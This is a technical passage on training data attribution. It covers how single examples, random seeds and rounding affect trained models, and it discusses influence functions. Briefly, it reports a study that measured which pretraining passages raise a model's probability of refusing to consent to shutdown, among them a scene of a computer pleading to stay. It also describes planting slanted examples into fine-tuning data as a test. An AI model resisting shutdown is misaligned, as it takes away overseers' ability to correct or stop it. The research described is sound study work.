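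The effect was also much weaker in a larger model. When Liu and colleagues continued pretraining a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion weights, perturbations changed only 2.3% of its top predictions after 1,000 steps, although more than a third of the generated texts still differed.

### Replacing one row of one batch

These experiments perturbed the weights directly. Speck and Shepard instead measured the effect of changing the data. They trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million weights. Each model was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text in 9,536 steps. The runs covered four conditions with eight seeds each. In three conditions, they replaced one row of the 256-row batch at step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. In the fourth, they changed nothing.

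The new row was 1,024 tokens long, with one of three 194-token passages in the middle of otherwise fixed text. The first passage described Jimmie Nicol, the drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964 and whose name appears four times in the training data. The second described Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly played on the band's records. The third was a string of random characters. For each seed, the four runs had identical weights just before step 200, and the arithmetic was repeatable afterwards, so all later differences came from the replaced row.

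To see whether the models had learned a passage, Speck and Shepard compared models trained on it with models trained on the other prose passage in the same surrounding text. After 50 steps, the models trained on a passage had lower loss on it, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented pianist and 0.044 for the real drummer. Nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A reduction of 0.04 nats means the model gives each correct token about 4% more probability on average. The models trained on a passage did better on it with all eight seeds.

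At the end of training, the measured differences were 0.010 nats in the expected direction for the pianist and 0.009 in the opposite direction for the drummer, and both could easily have been chance. For the pianist, Speck and Shepard calculate a minimum detectable effect of 0.025 nats, the smallest true difference that they would have had an 80% chance of detecting. The early effect was 0.039 nats, so it would probably have shown up if it had lasted at full strength. It therefore probably shrank, though a small remainder could have gone unnoticed.

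For the drummer, the minimum detectable effect was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the early effect of 0.044. The experiment would probably have missed this effect even if it had not shrunk, so the null result doesn't show that the effect vanished.

A larger experiment suggests that such effects fade without disappearing. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with thousands of substituted documents. They compared the result with the official model, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained on the same data in the same order, without the substitutions. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which of each pair to insert. At the end of the stage, a single insertion had raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token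 compared with its partner, across 4,832 pairs that the model had not seen before. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect.

The averages come from thousands of documents, and individual effects varied widely. Even with the counterfactual model for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out could identify only 3.8% of those inserted. The other substitutions also had an effect. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, became more predictable by 0.042 nats per token even when Banaei and colleagues had not inserted them, presumably because the model had trained on more papers like them. Inserting an arXiv paper made it more predictable by only another 0.023 nats per token.

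### Far apart in weights, but in the same basin

In Speck and Shepard's models, the effect of the passage's content faded, but the gap in the weights kept growing. For the passage about the pianist, the average weight distance between an altered run and the unaltered run with the same seed was 1.4 after 50 steps, 8.7 after 100, 220 around the middle of training, and 237 at the end. The gap in training loss on the same batches grew more than a hundredfold between steps 210 and 300, to about 0.01 nats, but then gradually fell to about 0.0015.

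To judge these numbers, Speck and Shepard also compared unaltered runs that had different seeds.

| | Altered run and unaltered run, same seed | Two unaltered runs, different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier (nats) | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Replacing one row moved the finished model almost half as far as changing the seed would, but the barrier was only 3.0% as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that the model stayed in the same basin.

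Neither ratio is exact. Models with different seeds have their units in different orders, which inflates the distance between them, so correcting for this would raise the 44.1%. The barrier between different seeds is also very high, so a barrier 3.0% as high can still matter. Halfway between two such models, the loss reached about 8.1 nats, compared with 10.8 for a model that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability.

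The content of the new row had almost no effect on how far the weights moved. Random characters moved them as far as the prose did, to within 2% at every point measured. Weight distance would therefore be a poor measure of what an example taught the model, because it mostly reflects that something disturbed the run.

We don't know how much that disturbance changed the models' behaviour. Speck and Shepard detected no difference between the two prose passages' effects on average loss on unseen text, but Liu and colleagues' results show that average loss can stay the same while many answers change. There was one sign of a side effect: at the end of training, models that had seen one passage differed from the unaltered runs by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen, in the same direction in all eight seeds. The experiment covers only one model size, one replacement step and one pair of prose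 passages, so a change at another point in training might behave differently.

### Rounding differences and admitting failure

Training runs can also differ when the data and the seed are the same, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of addition can then change the total. If we keep three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if we first add the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total is 1.01. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how a program divides up the work. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that changing one bit in the initial weights can do the same.

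Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) show in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* how this can affect whether a model admits failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on a puzzle in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. The training data contained 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that ended by admitting failure. They then gave the model 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Afterwards they measured how often it solved the puzzles and how often it admitted failure when it had not solved them.

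One experiment kept the seed and the order of the puzzles fixed and changed only how the program divided each batch of 32 responses into smaller groups for processing. With exact arithmetic, every way of dividing the batch would produce the same gradient from the same responses. The results with rounding were as follows:

| Responses processed at a time | Share of failures admitted | Share of puzzles solved |
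|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

The share of failures admitted ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Feng and colleagues got identical results all five times they repeated a run with the same division, so the differences came from the arithmetic. Changing the seed in 20 ordinary runs produced a similar spread in the share of failures admitted, from 0.257 to 0.903.

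Reinforcement learning probably helps small differences grow, because the model trains on its own responses and chooses each token partly at random. A slight change in probability can lead to a different token, then a different response and a different gradient. In these runs, the first set of responses was the same regardless of how the program divided the batch, and the runs diverged only after the first update.

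Runs can also split later in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, halfway through, and restarted it ten times with the same puzzles but different random choices of tokens. The finished models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, four of which measured how often a model used a set phrase rather than how often it admitted failure. The typical spread was much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Restarting the same run at step 240 gave a range of 18% to 53%.

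To test whether admitting failure was a special case, Feng and colleagues ran a control with the phrase "Thanks for the question." They put it in half of the fine-tuning examples, chosen without regard to whether the solution was right, so nothing in a prompt indicated when to use it. After reinforcement learning, 20 models used the phrase at rates between 0 and 90%. The researchers then ended each prompt with one of two markers and included the phrase in the examples only when the prompt ended with the first marker. Of the 20 models trained this way, 19 followed the rule perfectly at the end of training, and the other followed it more than 99% of the time. Since the phrase was the same in both cases, the difference came from how clearly the training data specified when to use it.

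Not every setup showed this instability. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the share of failures the model admitted ranged only from 0.673 to 0.814 across eight runs, and small trials with some other models did not show a large spread. But when training leaves a behaviour loosely specified, a tiny difference between runs can change it a lot.

Changing one training example could do the same, but this is an inference, because Feng and colleagues did not change any examples. It is plausible because the two disturbances are roughly similar in size. In a check of a single step, dividing the batch differently changed the update by about 1.9%. When Speck and Shepard replaced one row with the passage about the pianist, the gradient of that batch changed by about 2.2%. These are different quantities from different models, so the comparison is rough.

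The main reason for doubt is that rounding differences occurred at every step, and each restart also changed all later random choices. By contrast, a replaced example disturbs the run directly only when it is used in a training step. Kwok and colleagues show that a single disturbance can be enough, but that some networks become much less sensitive as training goes on.

If the inference is right, a document about cooking could change how often a model admits its mistakes without teaching it anything about mistakes. The same document might have the opposite effect with a different random seed.

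## Why the same deletion has different effects in different training runs

The effect of deleting an example can differ from seed to seed, so the leave-one-out effect is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on chance. Its average over training randomness is the signal, and is the answer to the average-case question. The variation from run to run is noise, which can hide the signal.

Suppose a developer trains one model with a document and one without it, using different seeds. The loss on a prompt is 2.25 with the document and 2.30 without. If the loss on that prompt has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the seeds alone could easily produce a difference of 0.05. The developer has to train more models to find out whether the document lowers the loss on average.

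### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the developer trains n models with the document and n without it, all with different seeds, and compares the average measurement in each group. If the measurement has a standard deviation of sd between runs, each average has a variance of sd²/n. The difference between two independent averages has twice that variance, so its standard deviation, called the standard error, is sd × √(2/n).

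Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that does exist. For this, the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 × sd × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

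runs per group ≈ 15.7 × (sd / effect)²

The developer's effect of 0.05 is half the standard deviation, so detecting it takes about 63 runs with the document and 63 without. Detecting an effect one tenth of the standard deviation takes about 1,570 runs with the example and 1,570 without.

The retrained models in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* allow a rough estimate of how large real effects are. For one experiment, Vary and colleagues trained an image classifier on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, with 40 seeds for each half. They found that, for the median test image, the variance in the model's output due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to which 25,000 photographs the model was trained on.

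To get from halves of a dataset to single examples, suppose that the effects of examples simply add up. An example in a random half of the data then contributes either its full effect or nothing, with equal probability, which has a variance of effect²/4. With N examples, the variance due to the data is about N × effect²/4. This gives

(sd / effect)² ≈ (seed variance / data variance) × N / 4

| Model and data | Examples | Seed variance / data variance | Rough number of runs per group |
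|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 3.43 | 670,000 |
| BERT on question-and-sentence pairs | 50,000 | 0.19 | 37,000 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 4,656 | 0.39 | 7,100 |

We calculated the last column ourselves, for an example with a typical effect. Some examples have much larger effects and would need far fewer runs. The numbers may be too low, because an example probably has a larger effect in half a dataset than in the whole. The GPT-2 figure also leaves out any shift that a seed causes equally on every subset.

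Noise from the random seed also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Researchers often test a method by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating its predictions with the retrained models' outputs. Vary and colleagues show that the measured correlation equals the true correlation divided by √(1 + r/k), where r is the seed variance divided by the data variance and k is the number of seeds per subset. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. They can correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset.

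The amount of noise between training runs depends on what we measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights using three different seeds. Accuracy varied more across the seeds than it did with any of the changes to the data or training recipe, which invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. But with all three seeds, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and its reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words.

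Questions about large groups of examples are often easier to answer, because the effects of many examples can add up while the noise stays about the same. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared language models of two sizes, each trained with three seeds. The examples with the highest and lowest contributions came from broadly the same domains across seeds, except in one run where learning failed.

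### Pairing runs by seed

A developer can reduce the noise by using each seed twice, once with the example and once without it, and averaging the differences within pairs. If a seed tends to give a high loss in both runs, subtracting one from the other removes that shared part. When both groups have the same standard deviation, the number of pairs needed is

pairs ≈ 15.7 × (1 − correlation) × (sd / effect)²

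where the correlation is between the two measurements that share a seed. For an effect one tenth of the standard deviation, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the requirement from 1,570 runs per group to 157 pairs. With no correlation, pairing saves nothing, and with a negative correlation it makes the comparison less precise.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested this on a simulated economy in which a program learns to set taxes. Sharma used 22 seeds to compare policies learned with and without a universal basic income, and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95% confidence interval from −0.097 to 0.018, so inequality might not have fallen at all. Pairing the runs narrowed the interval to between −0.052 and −0.027.

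Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the program settles into, and that adding the basic income only adjusts that regime. Pairing runs by seed should likewise help with neural networks when two runs with the same seed behave alike. The GPT-2 models that Speck and Shepard trained with and without a replaced row ended up in the same basin, which is encouraging for pairing. But in Feng and colleagues' experiments, rounding differences alone made how often the models admitted failure vary almost as much between runs with the same seed as between runs with different seeds. If deleting an example made those runs differ as much, pairing would hardly help.

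Pairing two runs also requires more than using the same seed, because deleting an example can reshuffle the remaining data. *LoRIF* prevented this in its GPT-2 deletion experiment by removing each deleted passage from its batch and leaving the other batches unchanged. It also used repeatable arithmetic and turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

### An early test against noise

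In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh tried to measure the noise in leave-one-out effects directly. They could retrain for every example because their datasets were tiny, with 150 images of three handwritten digits from MNIST and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained a small image classifier with ten seeds and saved it after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models. They then repeated this with each training image removed in turn.

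For every combination of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if removing the training image had no effect on average. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an effect. The mean p-values were as follows:

| What varied between runs | MNIST subset | CIFAR-10 subset |
|---|---|---|
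| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

When the starting weights varied, most effects were hard to tell from noise. Keeping the starting weights the same made the effects on the MNIST subset much clearer, but not for every model. With a pretrained image transformer, the mean p-value on the MNIST subset was 0.786 even though only the batch order varied. With the small classifier trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, the mean p-value was 0.761 for a sample of 1,000 combinations.

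However, the test underestimates the standard error. Its formula compares each of the 50 models trained with an image to each of the 50 trained without it, and treats the 2,500 differences as independent. They aren't, because they come from only 100 models. If the 50 models in each group were independent, the correct standard error would be about seven times larger than the formula's. But the five models saved from each run resemble each other, so each group has closer to ten independent observations, which would make the correct standard error about 16 times larger.

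This overcounting makes the p-values too low, so effects look more certain than they are. Nguyen and colleagues found that p-values fell when they used more saved models per run, and they interpreted this as greater stability. But the formula would tend to lower p-values even if the extra models contained no new information.

The test also ignores the pairing between models, which biases the p-values upwards. The models with and without an image started from the same ten sets of weights, so each model trained with the image has a counterpart trained without it. The test compares every model with every other, so it counts differences between starting weights as noise, although much of this noise would cancel within a pair. This may explain why the p-values average 0.692 on CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, a sound test would give an average of 0.5, and overcounting would only lower it.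 We therefore shouldn't read these p-values as exact probabilities.

A high p-value also does not mean that an image has no effect. By the sample-size rule, comparing ten independent runs with ten others reliably detects only effects larger than about 1.25 standard deviations. Removing one image out of 500 would rarely have an effect that large.

Nguyen and colleagues sensibly advise relying only on the rare effects that are consistent across runs, but such effects are hard to find. If none of the 250,000 combinations in the CIFAR-10 experiment had a real effect, a sound test at the 5% level would flag about 12,500 of them by chance.

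Later work has found more signal by averaging over more independent runs. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between average measured effects and average estimates from any attribution method they tried. *LoRIF* averaged over 50 paired seeds and found a mean rank correlation of 0.40 between its estimates and the measured effects of deleting 50 passages. If the measured effects had been pure noise, the correlation would have been close to zero. The experiments used different models and methods, so the number of seeds may not be the only reason for the difference. Noise remaining in the measured effects may also have lowered the correlation.

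### Influence as the ease of telling runs apart

More runs give a better estimate of the average effect, but the average may not be what we want to know. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) describes two harmful training examples. Deleting one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Deleting the other raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same.

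Both deletions raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. A developer who can retrain only once should delete the first example, because deleting the second will probably do nothing. Deleting the second is better if the developer can train 20 models and keep the best, because there is an 88% chance that at least one will gain the full point.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily an observer could tell whether training included the example. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to delete the example, trains a model, and shows the observer only a measurement of the model, such as its accuracy. A false alarm is saying the example was missing when it was there, and a miss is failing to notice that it was missing. If the observer requires stronger evidence before saying the example was missing, false alarms become rarer but misses become more common. The trade-off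 curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

We can calculate points on this curve for the two deletions if we assume that accuracy is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate, certain gain of 0.1 points | Miss rate, one-in-ten gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% |
| 20% | 63% | 72% |
| 50% | 31% | 45% |

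Which deletion is easier to detect depends on how many false alarms the observer can tolerate. An observer who can tolerate only a few will detect the rare, large gain more often, while one who can tolerate more will detect the certain gain more often.

A whole curve for every example would be unwieldy, so Panda and colleagues summarise it with one number, μ. They take two bell curves of equal width, one for runs with the example and one for runs without it, and let μ be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If the curves have this shape, any point on the trade-off curve gives the same value:

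μ = z(1 − false-alarm rate) − z(miss rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The sign of μ shows the direction of the effect, and examples can then be put in order.

This summary is justified because training consists of many small steps. Panda and colleagues adapt results from differential privacy, the study of how much a program's output reveals about any one person's data. When an observer combines weak clues from many similar steps, the combined trade-off curve approaches the bell-curve form, much as the sum of many random numbers approaches a bell curve. If each step has an influence of μ, k steps together have an influence of at most μ × √k. For example, 10,000 steps with an influence of 0.01 each have a combined influence of at most 1.

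The words "at most" matter here because later training can erase what an example did, so someone who measures only the finished model may learn much less than someone who follows every step. The final measurement also doesn't have to follow a bell curve, as with the deletion that helps in one run out of ten. Two bell curves of equal width can't represent a deletion that changes only how much the results vary, which is one reason Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare whole distributions.

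### Estimating this influence from one run

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the example. The f-INE algorithm instead collects its evidence during a single run on the full dataset:

1. At regular points in training, it computes the gradient of the loss on the test example and on a random batch that includes the training example in question. It records how similar the two gradients are, which approximates how much a step on that batch would lower the test loss.
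2. It does the same for a random batch without the training example.
3. It trains an auxiliary model from different starting weights and subtracts that model's similarities, to remove trends that would make successive records resemble each other.
4. It tries many thresholds for telling the two sets of records apart, calculates μ from the error rates at each, and keeps the value furthest from zero.

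This saves a lot of compute, although it requires training a second model. The method also relies on strong assumptions. It treats records from different points in one run as independent samples of what could happen across runs. The records "without" the example come from a model that has been training on it all along, so they don't describe a model that never trained on it. And because the algorithm keeps the most extreme value of μ, it may pick up chance differences, especially at thresholds where only a few records determine an error rate.

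Panda and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They added 50 negatively slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a public fine-tuning dataset. On ten test questions for each topic, the fine-tuned model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion. They then ranked the training examples by estimated influence on those answers. Over three training runs, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted Biden examples on average, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities, and an expected 20% for a random ranking.

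Relative to their average size, the f-INE scores also varied 64% less between runs than the LESS scores. One slanted example was a story about Biden's childhood with only a hint of cynicism. LESS missed it because its average gradient similarity was unremarkable, but a few unusually high similarity values put it in f-INE's top 10%.

These results suggest that f-INE is useful for finding planted examples, but they don't establish that it predicts leave-one-out effects, because Panda and colleagues didn't compare the scores with retraining. The scores' greater consistency isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a score that barely changes could be misleading if the example's true effect varies widely from run to run. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about a gradient-similarity method. On the MNIST subset, its scores had a mean p-value of 0.003, while the measured effects had a mean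 p-value of 0.331.

### When data change the odds

Sometimes a change to the data mainly affects how likely a run is to fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean pretraining text. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous low and stayed there for at least 600 steps. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights four times on data with 15% noise, changing only the seed. Two runs diverged, and in a third the loss jumped but soon recovered.

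Each model was trained with 20 seeds per setting to estimate the probability of divergence. None of the runs on clean data diverged. For a model with 540 million weights, no runs diverged with 30% noise, all 20 diverged with 70%, and the rate was in between for intermediate amounts. Models with more layers diverged more easily. One with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

Even 20 seeds is a small sample for this question. A 15% divergence rate means that three runs diverged, compared with none on clean data. If the noise made no difference and three of the 40 runs were going to diverge anyway, all three would be in the noisy group about 12% of the time. The steady rise in the rate across settings is stronger evidence that noise causes divergence than any single comparison.

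The effect also depends on the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues added QK-layernorm, which rescales the numbers that determine which other tokens a transformer draws on. With this change, none of the runs diverged even with 70% noise, which had previously made every run diverge.

Zhang and colleagues changed at least 5% of the data, so their results don't measure the effect of a single document. Suppose half of all runs diverge, and deleting one document lowers the rate to 49.9%. A yes-or-no outcome with even odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 500 times the effect of 0.001. By the sample-size rule, an unpaired comparison would need about 3.9 million runs in each group to detect that effect. Yet the same deletion could change whether any single run diverges.

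## Influence functions and the question they answer

Measuring one example's effect by retraining can take thousands of runs because results vary between random seeds. An influence function estimates the effect from a single finished model. We use calculus to find how the best weights would change if the example counted slightly less in training, then extrapolate linearly to removing the example entirely.

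### Deriving the formula

Suppose training on n examples finds the weights with the lowest average loss. To make one example count less, we subtract a small multiple, ε, of its loss. The best weights are now the ones that minimise

average loss − ε × loss on the example

At ε = 0, nothing has changed. At ε = 1/n, the example's own term has disappeared from the average, so this is the same as deleting it. (The other losses are still divided by n instead of n − 1, but that doesn't move the lowest point.)

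The gradient is zero at the lowest point, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The best weights for any given ε therefore satisfy

gradient of the average loss − ε × gradient of the example's loss = 0

As ε rises, the best weights have to move so that this stays true. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

Hessian × rate of movement of the weights − gradient of the example's loss = 0

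The Hessian is a table with one row and one column for every weight. Each entry tells us how fast the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves, so the whole table describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. Solving the equation gives

rate of movement of the weights = inverse Hessian × gradient of the example's loss

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction. A gradient of 1 moves the weights at a rate of 0.1 where the curvature is 10, but at a rate of 10 where the curvature is 0.1. An example can therefore shift the model a long way in directions where the rest of the data hardly constrain it.

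Deletion means ε = 1/n, so we multiply the rate by 1/n to get the change in the weights. To get the change in a measurement, we multiply each weight's change by the measurement's gradient for that weight and add up the results, which is called taking the dot product:

change on deletion ≈ (1/n) × measurement's gradient · (inverse Hessian × example's gradient)

The estimate of the leave-one-out effect is this number with the opposite sign.

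### Testing the formula on three numbers

In the model that outputs the mean of 2, 4 and 9, the loss on an example x is (output − x)². Its gradient is 2 × (output − x) and its curvature is 2. At the output of 5, the gradient for the 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The measurement is the output itself, so its gradient is 1. The formula predicts that deleting the 9 will change the output by

(1/3) × 1 × (1/2) × (−8) = −1.33

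The true change is −2. The formula underestimates the size of the change because the Hessian includes the 9's curvature. The three examples have a total curvature of 6, so the formula gives −8/6, or −1.33. After the deletion, the 2 and the 4 have a total curvature of 4, and −8/4 is −2.

For a dataset of n numbers, the formula gives (mean − x)/n, while the true change is (mean − x)/(n − 1). The estimate is a third too small for three numbers, but only 0.1% too small for a thousand.

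More data improves influence estimates less if the model also has more weights. For a linear model fit by least squares, the estimate equals the true change multiplied by (1 − leverage), where the leverage is the share of the curvature that comes from the deleted example. The leverages of all examples add up to the number of weights. With 1,000 examples and 10 weights, the average leverage is 1%, so the estimates are close. With 500 weights it is 50%, so a typical estimate is half the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins likewise report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has about as many weights as examples, or more.

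### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation follows one lowest point of the training loss as it moves, so it assumes there is only one. A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining may lead to a different one. The formula can't predict such a jump because it describes only how the current low point shifts.

The derivation also assumes that training has converged, meaning the gradient is zero. Developers usually stop earlier, to save compute or to avoid fitting the training data too closely. Suppose we train on 2, 4 and 9 and stop when the output reaches 4. If we then delete the 9 and continue until the output settles, it falls to 3, a change of −1. But if we had continued with all three numbers, it would have risen to 5. The change of −1 combines +1 from the extra training with −2 from the deletion.

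Finally, the Hessian must have an inverse. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and we can't divide by it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues) avoids the problem by replacing the single set of trained weights with an average over a distribution of nearby weights. Before training converges, the curvature can also be negative, as it is on top of the hump between the low points at 1 and −1, and dividing by it gives a movement in the wrong direction.

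Practical methods usually make two repairs. One is damping, which adds a small number, λ, to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.001, a flat direction has a curvature of 0.001 instead of zero, so the computed movement along it is large but finite. The other replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights. For the usual losses, this version never has negative curvature. With these repairs we can compute an answer for any network, but it may no longer be an estimate of what retraining would do.

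### Scaling up to 52 billion weights

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work was an image model with 300 million weights.

The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. It approximates a layer's part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. A correction then re-estimates the curvature in each direction.

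Grosse and colleagues also save compute by first multiplying the inverse Hessian by the measurement's gradient, which they need to do only once per measurement. Each training passage then requires only its own gradient and a dot product.

One measurement was the probability of a response in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

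Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models' typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a handful of them. The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the response. Reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero.

These findings describe estimated influence, and Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the models to check the estimates. They acknowledge that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks, and they checked their approximation against a different quantity, from an earlier paper with some of the same authors. They also considered only some of the layers, searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and studied the models before fine-tuning.

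### The effect of adjusting the current model

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions give a good answer to a different question: how would the weights respond if we tried to undo the example's effect while keeping the current model mostly as it is? The answer is called the proximal Bregman response function. To find it, we start from the trained weights and minimise

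average mismatch with the current outputs − ε × loss on the example + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

The mismatch is a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference that depends on the loss. For squared loss, it is the squared difference between the old and new outputs. For a language model, it is zero when the new model gives every token the same probability as the old one. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example, and the last term penalizes large changes to the weights.

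With the numbers 2, 4 and 9, no damping and ε = 1/3, the output w should minimise

(w − 5)² − (1/3) × (w − 9)²

The answer is 3, the same as after real deletion. With λ = 4/3, the last term limits the drop, and the output falls only to 4. So in this model, the new objective gives exactly the same result as retraining when there is no damping and training has converged.

To find out why influence estimates differ from retraining in neural networks, Bae and colleagues moved from one to the other in steps. They began with retraining from the original starting weights. They then started from the trained model instead, added the penalty for moving the weights, and replaced the training loss with the mismatch from the current outputs, which gave them the proximal Bregman response. Finally, they approximated this response with a straight line and solved the resulting equations approximately to get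 the influence estimate.

In their tests, most of the discrepancy came from the three steps that change the question. For most of the networks, the errors from the last two steps were at least ten times smaller. For logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training loss has only one lowest point, each step made little difference, and influence functions predicted the results of retraining well.

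For each of five image classifiers, 20 training images were deleted one at a time, and the estimated changes in test loss were compared with three alternatives. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
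| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates tracked the proximal Bregman response well, though less closely for LeNet. They were almost uncorrelated with the results of retraining from the original starting weights. With only 20 deletions, each correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so the differences between networks in that column mean little.

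The proximal Bregman response is useful for tasks such as finding wrong labels, where, as Bae and colleagues point out, one doesn't need to know exactly what retraining would do. It is less useful for explaining how a model came to behave as it does. If an early document changed which skills the model developed, a small adjustment to the finished model would not reveal that. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such large-scale changes and leave open how well the proximal Bregman response captures the parts of training that matter.

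### A shift in the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the same formula differently. They treat training as a random draw from the models a training procedure could produce. Deleting an example changes the models' probabilities, and they argue that influence functions approximate this change.

They call their approach distributional training data attribution. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the distributions of a measurement with and without the example. They list three ways to calculate it:

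- Mean influence is the average measurement with the example minus the average without it. This is the average-case leave-one-out effect.
- Variance influence is the variance without the example minus the variance with it, so it is positive if deletion makes the results less consistent.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest typical distance that we would have to move the results of one distribution to turn it into the other. For equal numbers of runs and a single measurement, we sort both sets of results, pair them in order, square the differences, average them and take the square root.

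Suppose that, depending on the seed, a prompt's loss is 2.0, 2.2 or 2.4 with the example and 1.9, 2.2 or 2.5 without it. Both averages are 2.2, so the mean influence is zero. The variance rises from 0.027 to 0.06 when the example is removed, so the variance influence is 0.033. The paired differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which gives a Wasserstein influence of about 0.08.

The link to influence functions goes through unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every step of a run. At each step, the procedure updates the sensitivity of the weights to down-weighting the example:

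new sensitivity = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × old sensitivity + new contribution from the example

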